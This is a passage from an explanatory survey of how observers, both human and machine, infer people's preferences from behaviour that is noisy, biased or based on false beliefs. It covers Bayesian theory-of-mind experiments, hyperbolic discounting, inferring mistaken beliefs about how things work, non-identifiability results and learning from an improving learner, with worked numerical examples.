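The student in this model looks only because the information may get her a better lunch. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people would also say her immediate goal was to find out what was behind the building, and that the model has no such goal. The model can still produce some behaviour that fits this goal. If the wall had a window near her starting point, she would sometimes go there first in the model, although she couldn't climb through it.

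Curiosity would weaken the elimination argument. Passing the Korean truck rules it out as the student's favourite only if she wouldn't have looked anyway. Suppose that a student with another favourite always looks, and that one who likes Korean best looks out of curiosity with probability q. After she has found the Lebanese truck and turned back, the chance that Mexican is her favourite is 1/(1 + 2q). That is 83% if q is 10%, and 50% if q is 50%.

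It therefore helps an observer to recognise when an action is meant to find something out. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, tested whether people can also tell what someone is trying to learn. They filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to guess either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent videos of the same volunteer, one from each task, and judged which was which. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

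In the first experiment, 100 observers were right 76% of the time. Observers' accuracy fell to 66% in the second, where players often guessed wrong, but it was still better than chance for players who had failed in both rounds. In both experiments, the box held coins in one round and a single larger object in the other, so the contents might have revealed the answer. Croom and colleagues therefore put the same 20 small cubes in the box for both rounds, and accuracy was 64%. It stayed at 64% when they cut the instructions to two sentences. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

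These observers knew that every player was trying to learn something, and they had only two possibilities to choose from. In a fifth experiment, Croom and colleagues first asked an open question about why people were shaking the boxes, and 75% of the answers mentioned seeking information. But shaking a closed box has few other purposes. Many actions are more ambiguous. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts a toe into a pool either to get in or to gauge the temperature.

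### The cost of the calculation

The student's plan depends on her rewards, so the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function. Baker and colleagues allowed seven reward levels for each truck, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 problems for three trucks. With six trucks, there would be 117,649. Exact planning under partial observation is intractable in general, so Baker and colleagues used approximate solutions.

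People presumably don't carry out the full joint inference. The 2017 paper claims only that their answers match its results, and suggests a way to reach them with less computation. An observer could start with no assumption about the student's beliefs, infer her desires from the full path, and then use those desires to work out what she had believed. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) reproduces the conclusion about the Mexican truck with a different, more efficient inference method.

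A researcher also has to write down in advance every belief, desire and action that the observer may consider. Since 2025 several groups have used language models for this work. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically chooses which beliefs and goals to include in the model, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is under each goal.

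Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, adapted the food trucks to a written task. Someone walks through several rooms until she can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to a Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The right conclusion is that she likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Spreading probability evenly over the 20 hypotheses in the task would give this one 5%. Asked directly, the language model GPT-4o gave it 1.2%. When GPT-4o only estimated how probable each move was under each hypothesis, and a separate calculation combined the estimates using Bayes' rule, the probability rose to 48.4%. Two other prompting methods made GPT-4o more confident that she liked Chinese food best, the mistake of judging by her final choice.

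Gelpí and colleagues repeated the test with ten different walks and seven language models. The combined method's answers correlated significantly with the exact Bayesian answers for all seven models. Asking the models directly did not produce a significant correlation for any of them, and having them do the Bayesian arithmetic themselves did so for only three. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgements on this task, so their claim that the method matches human intuition relies on the similar experiments by Baker and colleagues.

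Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, compared machines with people on the original 78 food-truck scenarios. In their system, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, turns the instructions and pictures into a formal description of the campus and the student, and a separate program does the planning and Bayesian inference. The system's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.75 for desires and 0.80 for beliefs. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 0.45 and 0.52 by itself, and Gemini alone reached 0.23 and 0.01.

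Misreading the pictures cannot fully explain Gemini's failure, because it scored no better (0.19 and 0.03) when Ying and colleagues gave it the formal description and asked it to do the inference. The language models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well newer ones would do without help. The combined system is also limited, because it reads the picture one grid cell at a time and needs someone to state the rules of the world explicitly, including that the student cannot walk through buildings.

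## Preferences of planners who are ignorant or give in to temptation

The student in the food-truck model could be wrong about where the trucks were, but her other errors were random. Many human errors follow a pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes only random error will conclude that this person wants to smoke, and will become more confident of this each time the person smokes.

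A false belief doesn't explain the smoker's behavior well either. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016–2019), an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, considers the explanation that he briefly believes smoking is good for him and regrets it afterwards. But a Bayesian agent changes its beliefs only after observing something, and a craving is not an observation about the world. Evans and colleagues therefore model a demonstrator who can be ignorant, tempted or both, and an observer who infers which.

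### Discounting that reverses preferences

Their account of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd).

The discount rate k determines how quickly rewards lose value with delay. If k = 1 and delay is measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person offered $100 today takes it. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

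This reversal cannot happen with a constant discount factor, such as 0.99 per step. Both sums then grow in value by the same proportion as they come closer, so whichever was worth more stays worth more.

### Five things that describe a planner

Evans and colleagues describe a person by θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α), where

- p(s) is her belief, the probability she gives to each state of the world, such as whether a shop is open;
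- U is her utility function, which plays the role of the reward function;
- Y is her type, which is either a planner who does not discount, a Naive discounter or a Sophisticated one;
- k is her discount rate;
- α is the noise parameter, which works like β in the Boltzmann formula.

She chooses by that formula, with expected utility in place of the Q-value. If she knows the state of the world, the expected utility of an action a that she imagines taking in state s, d steps from now, is

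EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, d + 1, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. If she is unsure of the state, she plans and updates her belief as the student in the food-truck model did.

The two kinds of discounter differ only in how they predict a′. A Naive planner assumes she will weigh her options then as she does now, so she predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1. A Sophisticated planner knows that whatever is close at that moment will tempt her, so she predicts a′ using a delay of 0. Both use a delay of 0 when they act, so only the Sophisticated planner predicts her own behaviour correctly.

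The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer all of θ, not only the planner's utilities. Evans and colleagues treat all values within fixed bounds as equally likely beforehand, consider a limited number of values in each range, and calculate the probability of every combination.

### Two ways to lunch

Their main example is a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. On the map in the online book, D1 is 4 steps from the starting point and D2 is 5 steps away in a different direction. The direct route to the cafe takes 7 steps and passes D2. A 9-step route avoids D2 but passes the noodle shop.

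Alice sets off along the direct route to the cafe, but turns off at D2 and eats a donut. This makes little sense for someone who does not discount. If she wanted a donut, D1 was nearer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Beth takes the longer route and eats at the cafe.

The same tastes can produce both walks. Suppose that a donut is worth 10 to each woman, the cafe is worth 24, and k = 3. (The paper also gives each restaurant a second utility that arrives one step after the first, so that a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant later. The example works without it.)

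| Option | Value from the starting point | Value from the corner by D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, 4 steps from the start | 0.77 | |
| D2, 5 steps from the start | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| Cafe by the direct way, 7 steps | 1.09 | 2.40 |
| Cafe by the longer way, 9 steps | 0.86 | |

Alice is Naive. When she leaves, the direct route to the cafe has the highest value, and she expects her preference to stay the same. At the corner, the donut is one step away and the cafe is three, so she chooses the donut. Beth is Sophisticated and knows that the direct route would end at D2, which is worth only 0.63 to her now, so she takes the longer route as the best remaining option. If the longer route were blocked, she would go straight to D1, as Evans and colleagues also predict for a planner like her.

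Alice's donut is therefore evidence that she likes the cafe more. With these values for k and the donut, she takes her path only if the cafe is worth between 17 and 25. Below 17 she would go straight to D1, and above 25 she would walk past D2. Beth's path requires a narrower range, from 22 to 25, and no cafe value would produce it if k were 1 or less. The paper's full model has the same dependence, explaining Beth's path best when her discount rate and her liking for the cafe are in balance.

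### One path, several explanations

Temptation is only one explanation for each walk. Alice may not have known D1 was open, and Beth may have been on her way to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

| Path | Possible explanation | What it implies about tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's, ending at D2 | She gave in to temptation | The cafe is better than donuts, but not by too much |
| Alice's | She did not know that D1 was open | Donuts are better than the cafe |
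| Alice's | She prefers the donuts at D2 | D2 is better than D1 and the cafe |
| Beth's, ending at the cafe | She avoided temptation | The cafe is better than donuts, but not by too much |
| Beth's | She thought the noodle shop was open | Noodles are better than the cafe, and the cafe is better than donuts |
| Either | She made random errors | Little |

The observer's conclusions about Beth's beliefs and tastes are linked, as they were for the student. Her route suggests that she loves noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it gives no information about her taste for noodles if she knew the shop was closed.

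Bayes' rule also favours explanations that hold for a wider range of preferences. Suppose the observer knows that a donut is worth 10 to Beth and thinks the cafe and the noodles are each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 50. A Sophisticated planner with k = 3 takes the longer way only if the cafe is worth between 22 and 25, and the chance of that is 6%. Another kind of person doesn't discount, hardly minds walking and wrongly believes the noodle shop is open. She takes the same way whenever she values noodles above the cafe and the cafe above a donut, and the chance of that is 32%. If the two kinds of people are equally common, someone who takes the longer way is about five times as likely to have the false belief as to be the Sophisticated planner.

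### Three experiments

Evans and colleagues then asked whether people explain these walks in the same way. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the walker go to the vegetarian cafe twice. They then saw one of the two walks, knowing that the walker had accurate knowledge, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The alternatives included a wish for variety and a simple preference for donuts or a long walk.

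This is fairly weak evidence that people think of temptation unprompted. People in a pilot study wrote the explanations, but the 120 participants were given them, and the earlier visits to the cafe had already made a simple preference for donuts less likely.

The second experiment removed both aids. Thirty-one people wrote an explanation of Alice's path and 40 wrote one of Beth's, with no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge. For Beth's path, the noodle shop was closed. The model could represent most of the explanations. One participant wrote that the walker had not known about the nearer donut store, and another that the noodle shop turned out to be closed. Participants also mentioned temptation, but less often than false beliefs or plain preferences. The model ranked the explanations similarly because, as noted above, temptation requires utilities in a narrow range.

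According to the paper, the three highest-scoring explanations were the same for people and the model on both paths. But the model scored only four explanations, so this only means that both rankings put the same one last. Two random rankings would do that a quarter of the time for each path.

The third experiment directly tested people's inferences about preferences. Fifty people saw the same walker on three occasions. She ate at the donut chain twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, taking Beth's longer route to the cafe. An observer who allows only for random error would conclude that she prefers donuts and went to the cafe by mistake. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and 54% of the participants judged that she does.

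The paper reports 54%, plus or minus 7 points, as a 95% confidence interval, but for 27 people out of 50, 7 points is only one standard error. A 95% interval would be about 14 points either way, from 40% to 68%, so the result doesn't establish that most people would choose the cafe. If all 50 people had chosen by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have picked the cafe about a third of the time.

The near match between 54% and 0.59 is also less informative than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every participant had thought the cafe was 59% likely and picked the likelier answer, all 50 would have picked the cafe. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the observer thinks very noisy walkers are rare.

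The result is good evidence against the simple theory that people judge preferences by counting choices, under which nearly everyone would have said donuts. But confused participants might also have split evenly. A second group that saw the same three meals, with no donut store on the direct route, would have helped to rule this out.

None of the experiments tests whether the inferences are true. The walkers are fictional and have no real preferences, so the model's inferences can only be compared with the conclusions other people draw. If people were too quick to see temptation in a detour, a model that shared this mistake would score well. Evans and colleagues say the two priorities for further work are finding another standard and moving to more realistic domains.

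### Procrastinators and players who never explore

The online book applies the method to two more problems, both with simulated behaviour. In the first, someone has a task to finish before a deadline. Doing the work lowers their utility by 1, the reward comes a day later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1.

Suppose the reward is 4 and the person is a Naive planner with k = 2. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33. Working tomorrow looks better, at −1/3 + 3.9/5, or 0.45, because she discounts the cost too when it is a day away. She makes the same comparison each day and waits for eight days in total. By then the reward has fallen to 3.2 and she can't wait any longer. Working is now worth −1 + 3.2/3, or 0.07, which is slightly better than not working at all, so she works. A person with the same reward who doesn't discount would have worked on the first day.

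The book compares two observers who watch someone put off a task until the last moment. The first assumes that she does not discount. With two days left, this observer is almost certain that she doesn't care about the task, and gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do it at the last minute. When she does, the observer has to conclude that she cares a great deal and that her choices are extremely noisy. The second observer allows for Naive discounting and gives a probability of about 0.2. When she does the task, this observer raises its estimate of her reward and hardly changes its estimate of how noisy her choices are.

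The second problem is a bandit problem in which the player passes up a chance to learn. One machine always gives chocolate. The other either always gives champagne or always gives nothing, and the player thinks there is a 30% chance that it gives champagne. The observer knows this, and knows that champagne is worth 20 to the player, but has to infer the value of chocolate, c. The player chooses chocolate.

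If he has n rounds and plans ahead, trying the unknown machine first is worth 0.3 × 20n + 0.7 × (n − 1)c, because he returns to chocolate if he gets nothing. Staying with chocolate is worth nc. He should therefore explore unless

c > 6n / (0.3n + 0.7).

If a player plans perfectly, then with two rounds, refusing to explore means that chocolate is worth more than 9.2 to him, and with ten rounds, it means more than 16.2. A short-sighted player who considers only the current round refuses whenever chocolate is worth more than 6, however many rounds remain. An observer who assumes perfect planning will therefore overestimate how much a short-sighted person likes familiar things, and the error grows with the number of rounds.

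### What these planners already know

Unlike the office worker who has never tried the second cafe, the people in all these examples know their own utilities. The bandit player is unsure which prize a machine gives, but he knows how much he would enjoy champagne.

They don't learn about themselves either. After ten lunches at D2, a Naive Alice still leaves for the cafe expecting to get there. A real person would probably notice that she keeps stopping at D2 and start taking the longer way. She would then have switched from Alice's route to Beth's without any change in her tastes, and an observer who assumed a fixed type would have to attribute one of the two routes to noise.

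### Later work on biased planners

*More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) infers a different human limit, memory decay, from the behaviour of simulated people navigating an environment. The method recovered their true memory limits from fewer than 100 steps. Simulation provides an independent standard to check the inferences against, which the lunch experiments lacked, but it can't show whether real people forget in the way the model assumes.

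Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask how much an observer could learn from unlimited data. They add a third kind of discounter, the Resolute planner, who keeps to her original plan even after her preferences change. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The Resolute planner joins and exercises, the Naive planner joins but then goes home, and the Sophisticated planner never joins.

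Their main result is that, in nearly every environment, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour is not enough to determine what would be best for that person. Some other reward function would produce exactly the same behaviour but a different best plan for someone who discounts at a constant rate. This holds even if the observer knows the person's type, discount rate and noise.

For example, a person with discount rate k = 1 can have a treat worth 3 now or start a course. The course may be worth nothing today and 4 tomorrow, or 2 today and nothing tomorrow. In both cases it is worth 2 to her now, so she chooses it equally often in each. Without discounting, the course would be worth more than the treat in the first case and less in the second.

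The observer could separate these two cases by having her decide a day in advance. The course would then be worth 1.33 to her in the first case and 1 in the second, against 1.5 for the treat, so she would choose the course at a different rate in each case. This works only because the observer knows how she discounts. An observer who also has to infer her biases faces a wider problem, because a person's biases and preferences carry more information than their behaviour, as Armstrong (2021) writes in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*.

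## Preferences of people with a wrong idea of how things work

The walkers on the restaurant map knew where every street led, but people are often wrong about what their own actions will do. That is why they hit tennis balls into the net or skid on icy roads. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such errors as sensible choices by someone with a mistaken idea of how things work. They first infer the mistaken idea from tasks whose goals the observer knows, and then use it to infer what the person is trying to do in other tasks.

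### Working out what someone thinks the controls do

The dynamics of a situation are the rules by which actions change it. An observer can measure the real dynamics by recording what happens after each action. That record doesn't show what the person expected to happen, so the observer has to infer her expectations from the actions she chose.

Reddy and colleagues assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the Q-values that would be correct if her own idea of the dynamics, T, were true:

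Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that T predicts.

Here γ is the discount factor and V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′) is the value of being in s′. In ordinary IRL the observer knows T and looks for R. In this first stage the observer knows R, because the experimenter set the task, and looks for T. A computer searches for the T and the Q-values that minimise

−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ (error in the Q equation)².

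The first term is small when the model makes her actual actions probable. The second, weighted by the constant ρ, is small when the Q-values agree with T. Without the second term, the Q-values could fit her actions and imply nothing about her expectations. Each task has its own Q-values because the goals differ, but all tasks share one T.

Observing her on one task is not enough to infer T. If she always heads for the same target, a T in which anything she does takes her straight there can explain her actions. With several targets, the same T has to explain her behaviour on the way to each of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried requiring every command to correspond to some move that is really possible. Under this constraint, the inferred T can have the "left" button moving her down, but not carrying her across the map.

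Once the observer has T, they can run IRL on a new task with her T in place of the real dynamics, which gives her reward function. They can also use T to correct her commands as she gives them. If she presses "left" expecting to go down, the machine moves her down. Correcting her commands doesn't require knowing her final destination.

### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

The first simulated user moved around a grid of 49 cells using buttons that did not do what she thought. Any cell could be the target. The method recovered her beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. It did much better when she confused the buttons in the same way everywhere than when her confusion differed from cell to cell.

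Another simulated user steered a point with arrow keys. The keys changed its acceleration, but she believed that they set its speed directly and that inertia did not exist, so she kept overshooting the target. The method recovered both false beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer rewards from a user with scrambled buttons. Standard IRL failed under the assumption that she knew the real dynamics, but found accurate rewards when it used the T their method had learned. A competing method that estimated her rewards and T together did better than random but much worse than learning T first on known tasks.

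The study with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The T that best explained their unassisted play was that of a slower version of the game, with smaller forces. They played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed.

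With the correction switched on, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, and the craft flew 30% slower on average. On a 7-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results show that the correction helps, but they are weaker evidence that the players held the false belief. A player who knows exactly how strong gravity is but reacts late would also look like someone playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might instead know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought. The correction also slowed the craft, which might make the game easier for anyone, and the study did not compare it with another kind of help.

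The method also assumes that T stays the same. This may have been roughly true in the study, since players without help tended to disagree that they had improved over time (3.08, where 4 is neutral). Someone who practised for weeks would presumably correct her T, and an observer still using the old one would start to misread her.

The lander study tested only the correction of commands. The evidence that the method recovers rewards comes entirely from simulated users.

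### One tap, several explanations

Everyone in the lander study was trying to land between the flags, and the observer knew this. When the observer doesn't know the goal, the same action can be consistent with opposite preferences.

Suppose a traveller finds an unmarked shower tap in every hotel room, and first turns it to the left in 92% of them. One direction gives hot water and the other cold. Let p be the probability she gives to hot water being on the left, and g how much more she values hot water than cold, so that g is negative if she prefers cold. For a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, the difference in value between turning left and turning right is

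(2p − 1) × g.

She turns left 92% of the time whenever this product is 2.4.

| What she prefers | Size of the preference | Chance she gives to hot water on the left | How often she turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 3 | 90% | 92% |
| Hot water | 12 | 60% | 92% |
| Cold water | 3 | 10% | 92% |

For any preference of at least 2.4, for hot or for cold, there is some belief that would explain the 92%. Data from more hotels will not help identify the preference, because it will only make the estimate of the 92% more precise.

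What she does after seeing the result might reveal a preference that her first choice hid. If the water runs cold and she immediately turns the tap the other way, we would naturally conclude that she wanted hot water and was mistaken about the tap. But this assumes that she now understands the tap and acts on that understanding.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review of methods from economics and computer science, shows how general the problem is by counting unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, unlimited observation of a person's choices gives 20 independent choice probabilities, two for each state. But there are 30 rewards to find, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads add another 270 unknowns.

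### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends the problem from false beliefs to any kind of irrationality. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including her false beliefs, biases and reasoning. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

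Their first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces exactly the observed behaviour. This holds even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly. It also covers learners, because a policy can depend on everything that has happened to the person so far. So the traveller who turns the tap back may still want cold water, if her planner ignores that preference.

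An assistant that has to act without knowing R has no safe option either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest that any course of action could cause. For example, if it tossed a coin between hot and cold water, its average loss would be half the loss from choosing wrong, whichever she wanted.

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, and such a preference should rule out planners built to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose that the traveller always turns the tap left. These explanations all fit:

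- She wants nothing, and her planner produces a left turn regardless.
- She values turning left for its own sake, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She dislikes turning left, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are all absurd, but their programs are about as short as possible. Any correct description of p and R also describes her behaviour, because running p on R produces it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that program plus a few extra lines. This is true even if the shortest program works by computing what she really wants, because the absurd explanation can contain that whole program and relabel its output.

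If a planner p and a reward function R fit her behaviour, so does −R combined with a planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before planning. Written as programs, the two explanations differ by a few characters. The second describes someone who wants to be healthy and sometimes slips as someone who wants to be ill and usually fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to state how strong this effect is for her, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even within one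 person.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't identify the correct explanation if a wrong one is equally short. The proved results do depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the correct explanation to do so. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not break the tie.

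Looking at how a person reaches a decision can help in principle. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. If the observer could read her reasoning as a computer program, its variables would show which explanation was right. But the observer would first have to know what the variables in her head stand for, which is hard for the same reasons that inferring her preferences is hard.

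Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, which the observer cannot learn from observation alone. People routinely infer each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The children who watched Ernie with the boxes assumed that he would rather not climb and that he liked fruit.

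### What the observer can add

The method for the lander adds tasks with known rewards. Suppose the traveller in the shower example has to run a hot bath for somebody else, for a payment worth 3 to her. If she turns the tap left 92% of the time, p must be 90%. If she turns it left 77% of the time for her own shower, the product is 1.2, so she prefers hot water by 1.5.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that uses the same idea. A server presumably wants to win the game, so where she aims shows how she thinks each direction affects her chances. The study also had to restrict the form her beliefs could take. Calibration like this works only if the beliefs and the amount of noise carry over from the known task to the unknown one.

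The observer can also ask people what they believe. The economist Charles Manski has argued for this because choices usually fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists have commonly chosen among these combinations by assuming particular expectations, but Manski would rather measure expectations by asking people how probable they think various outcomes are.

If the traveller answers 90%, her choices imply that she prefers hot water by 3. Small errors in the answer matter more when she is unsure. An answer of 60% implies a preference of 12, 55% implies 24, and 45% implies that she prefers cold water by 24. Asking also works poorly for knowledge that people can't put into words. For example, few lander players could say how strong they think gravity is.

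Another option is to assume that a person has the same biases in every task. This helps in the lander method, where one T has to fit all nine landing sites. But it is not enough when the observer knows none of the rewards. A traveller who has the tap the wrong way round in every hotel, and who wants the opposite of what the observer thinks in each, would still behave as the observer predicts. To rule this out, the observer has to know at least one reward or assume that people get what they want more often than not.

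Economists more often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate beliefs from records of what happened. This assumption fails for the lander players. In the shower example, an observer who made it would conclude that the traveller likes hot water if the left tap runs hot, and cold water if it runs cold. Rawat and Rust note that recent methods which avoid modelling the dynamics still implicitly assume rational expectations.

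Even when a person's beliefs are correct, their behavior does not determine their rewards. Rawat and Rust give the example of setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, which always fits perfectly. To rule out such solutions, the observer can fix the reward of one action in every state, or watch the same person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. If the fixed reward is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions for new situations may be too. Rawat and Rust also say there is little work on distinguishing an inability to find the best action from false beliefs.

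### Reporting every reward that fits

The observer can instead report all the compatible reward functions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators who all want the same thing. For each demonstrator, the observer declares an upper limit, ε, on how much reward that person's behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour. A reward function belongs to the feasible set if, under it, every demonstrator's loss is within their limit. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink but never grow.

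The observer doesn't need to know what people believe or why they fall short. The theory does require the real dynamics and a correct limit on how much worse each person's choices are than the best ones. Suppose the tap runs cold on the left, hot and cold water are each worth between 0 and 1, and a guest turns left. With a limit of 0.1, the feasible set contains only rewards under which hot water is at most 0.1 better than cold. If she strongly prefers hot water and misunderstood the tap, her real preference is not in the set. A limit of 1 would include it, but would exclude nothing. If a second guest with the same tastes knows the tap and turns right, a limit of 0.1 for her would rule out a strong preference for cold.

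Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. The score was how much reward the truly best behaviour would lose under the inferred reward function, so lower is better. The method's score fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that treats demonstrators as Boltzmann choosers barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Such methods tend to assign high rewards to places people visit often, even if people go there only because they don't know a shorter way.

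In a second test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. The score fell to 0.002, compared with 0.330 for the standard method. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. This model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one in 75% of comparisons, while the standard method averaged 32%.

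Scores like these require a single reward function, but the feasible set always contains useless ones, such as a function that values every action equally, so that nobody can lose anything. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline they assume to be much worse, such as acting at random. This is another normative assumption, though a mild one. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results. They acknowledge as a limitation that they have no more principled way to set them.

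Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about behaviour in new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. An observer can therefore report all of these reward functions, rely on the predictions they share, and leave the other predictions open.

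## Recovering a reward from a series of improving policies

The lander players and the walkers on the restaurant map made mistakes, and the methods for inferring what they wanted treated their policies as fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that most work on imperfect demonstrators makes the same assumption. A learner's policy changes, and the direction of the change may show what the learner wants.

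*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with two friends. Alice is Japanese and learns a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob watches, but he speaks no Japanese and nobody explains the rules. If he can work out what Alice is trying to achieve from her progress, including the mistakes she stops making, he may end up playing better than she does.

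Bob's problem is to find the reward function that explains why Alice moved from one policy, π1, to the next, π2.

### From one improvement to a reward

To solve it, Bob needs an exact account of how she improves. In the simplest account, Alice works out the Q-value of every action on the assumption that she will otherwise go on playing as in π1, and then always takes the best action. The new policy is better than the old one, but it never tries anything else, and real learners do. Jacq and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the reward, equal to α times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices. The best improvement on π1 is then

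π2(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Z(s).

This is the Boltzmann formula with α in place of 1/β, and Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q is the value of each action under π1, with the bonus included:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of [Q(s′, a′) − α ln π1(a′ | s′)],

where the average runs over the next states s′ and the actions a′ that π1 takes there. Bob can get from here to the reward r in three steps.

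1. Taking logarithms gives α ln π2(a | s) = Q(s, a) − α ln Z(s). So π2 reveals the Q-values, apart from an amount that depends only on the state.
2. Adding an amount f(s) to all the Q-values in a state has the same effect as changing the reward to r(s, a) + f(s) − γ × the average of f(s′). This change is called shaping. The added amounts cancel along every route except for the one at the start, so the best policy stays the same. It follows that α ln π2 is the exact Q-function of π1 for some shaped reward, r̄.
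3. Putting α ln π2 in place of Q in the equation above, and solving for the reward, gives

r̄(s, a) = α ln π2(a | s) + αγ × the average over s′ of KL(π1 ‖ π2).

The KL divergence in the last term is the average of ln(π1/π2) over the actions that π1 takes in state s′. It is zero if the two policies are the same in that state, and grows as they become more different. The published proof omits a factor of α when taking the logarithm, but its final formula is correct.

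If Alice has finished learning, π1 and π2 are the same and the KL term vanishes. The reward is then the logarithm of her action probabilities, which Rawat and Rust say always fits. While she is still learning, the KL term corrects for her having chosen π2 while expecting to follow π1 for the rest of the game.

The model describes people who know what they like but are still working out how to get it. It assumes that the learner evaluates her current policy correctly, which the office worker in the two-cafe problem could not do for a cafe she had never tried. That problem also has only one state, so the KL term is the same for both cafes and π1 adds no information.

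### A skier at a fork

A small example shows why the correction matters. A skier can take an easy run, worth 1 to her, or a steep run that forks halfway down. One branch has fresh powder, worth 3, and the other is ice, worth −3. At first she makes both choices at random. Let α and γ both be 1.

If she keeps choosing at random at the fork, the steep run is worth 0 on average, plus a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69. This is less than 1, so after one improvement she takes the steep run only 42% of the time, although when she does, she picks the powder 99.8% of the time.

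| Route | Worth to her | Estimate without the KL term | Estimate with the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy run | 1 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Steep run, then powder | 3 | −0.86 | 1.45 |
| Steep run, then ice | −3 | −6.86 | −4.55 |

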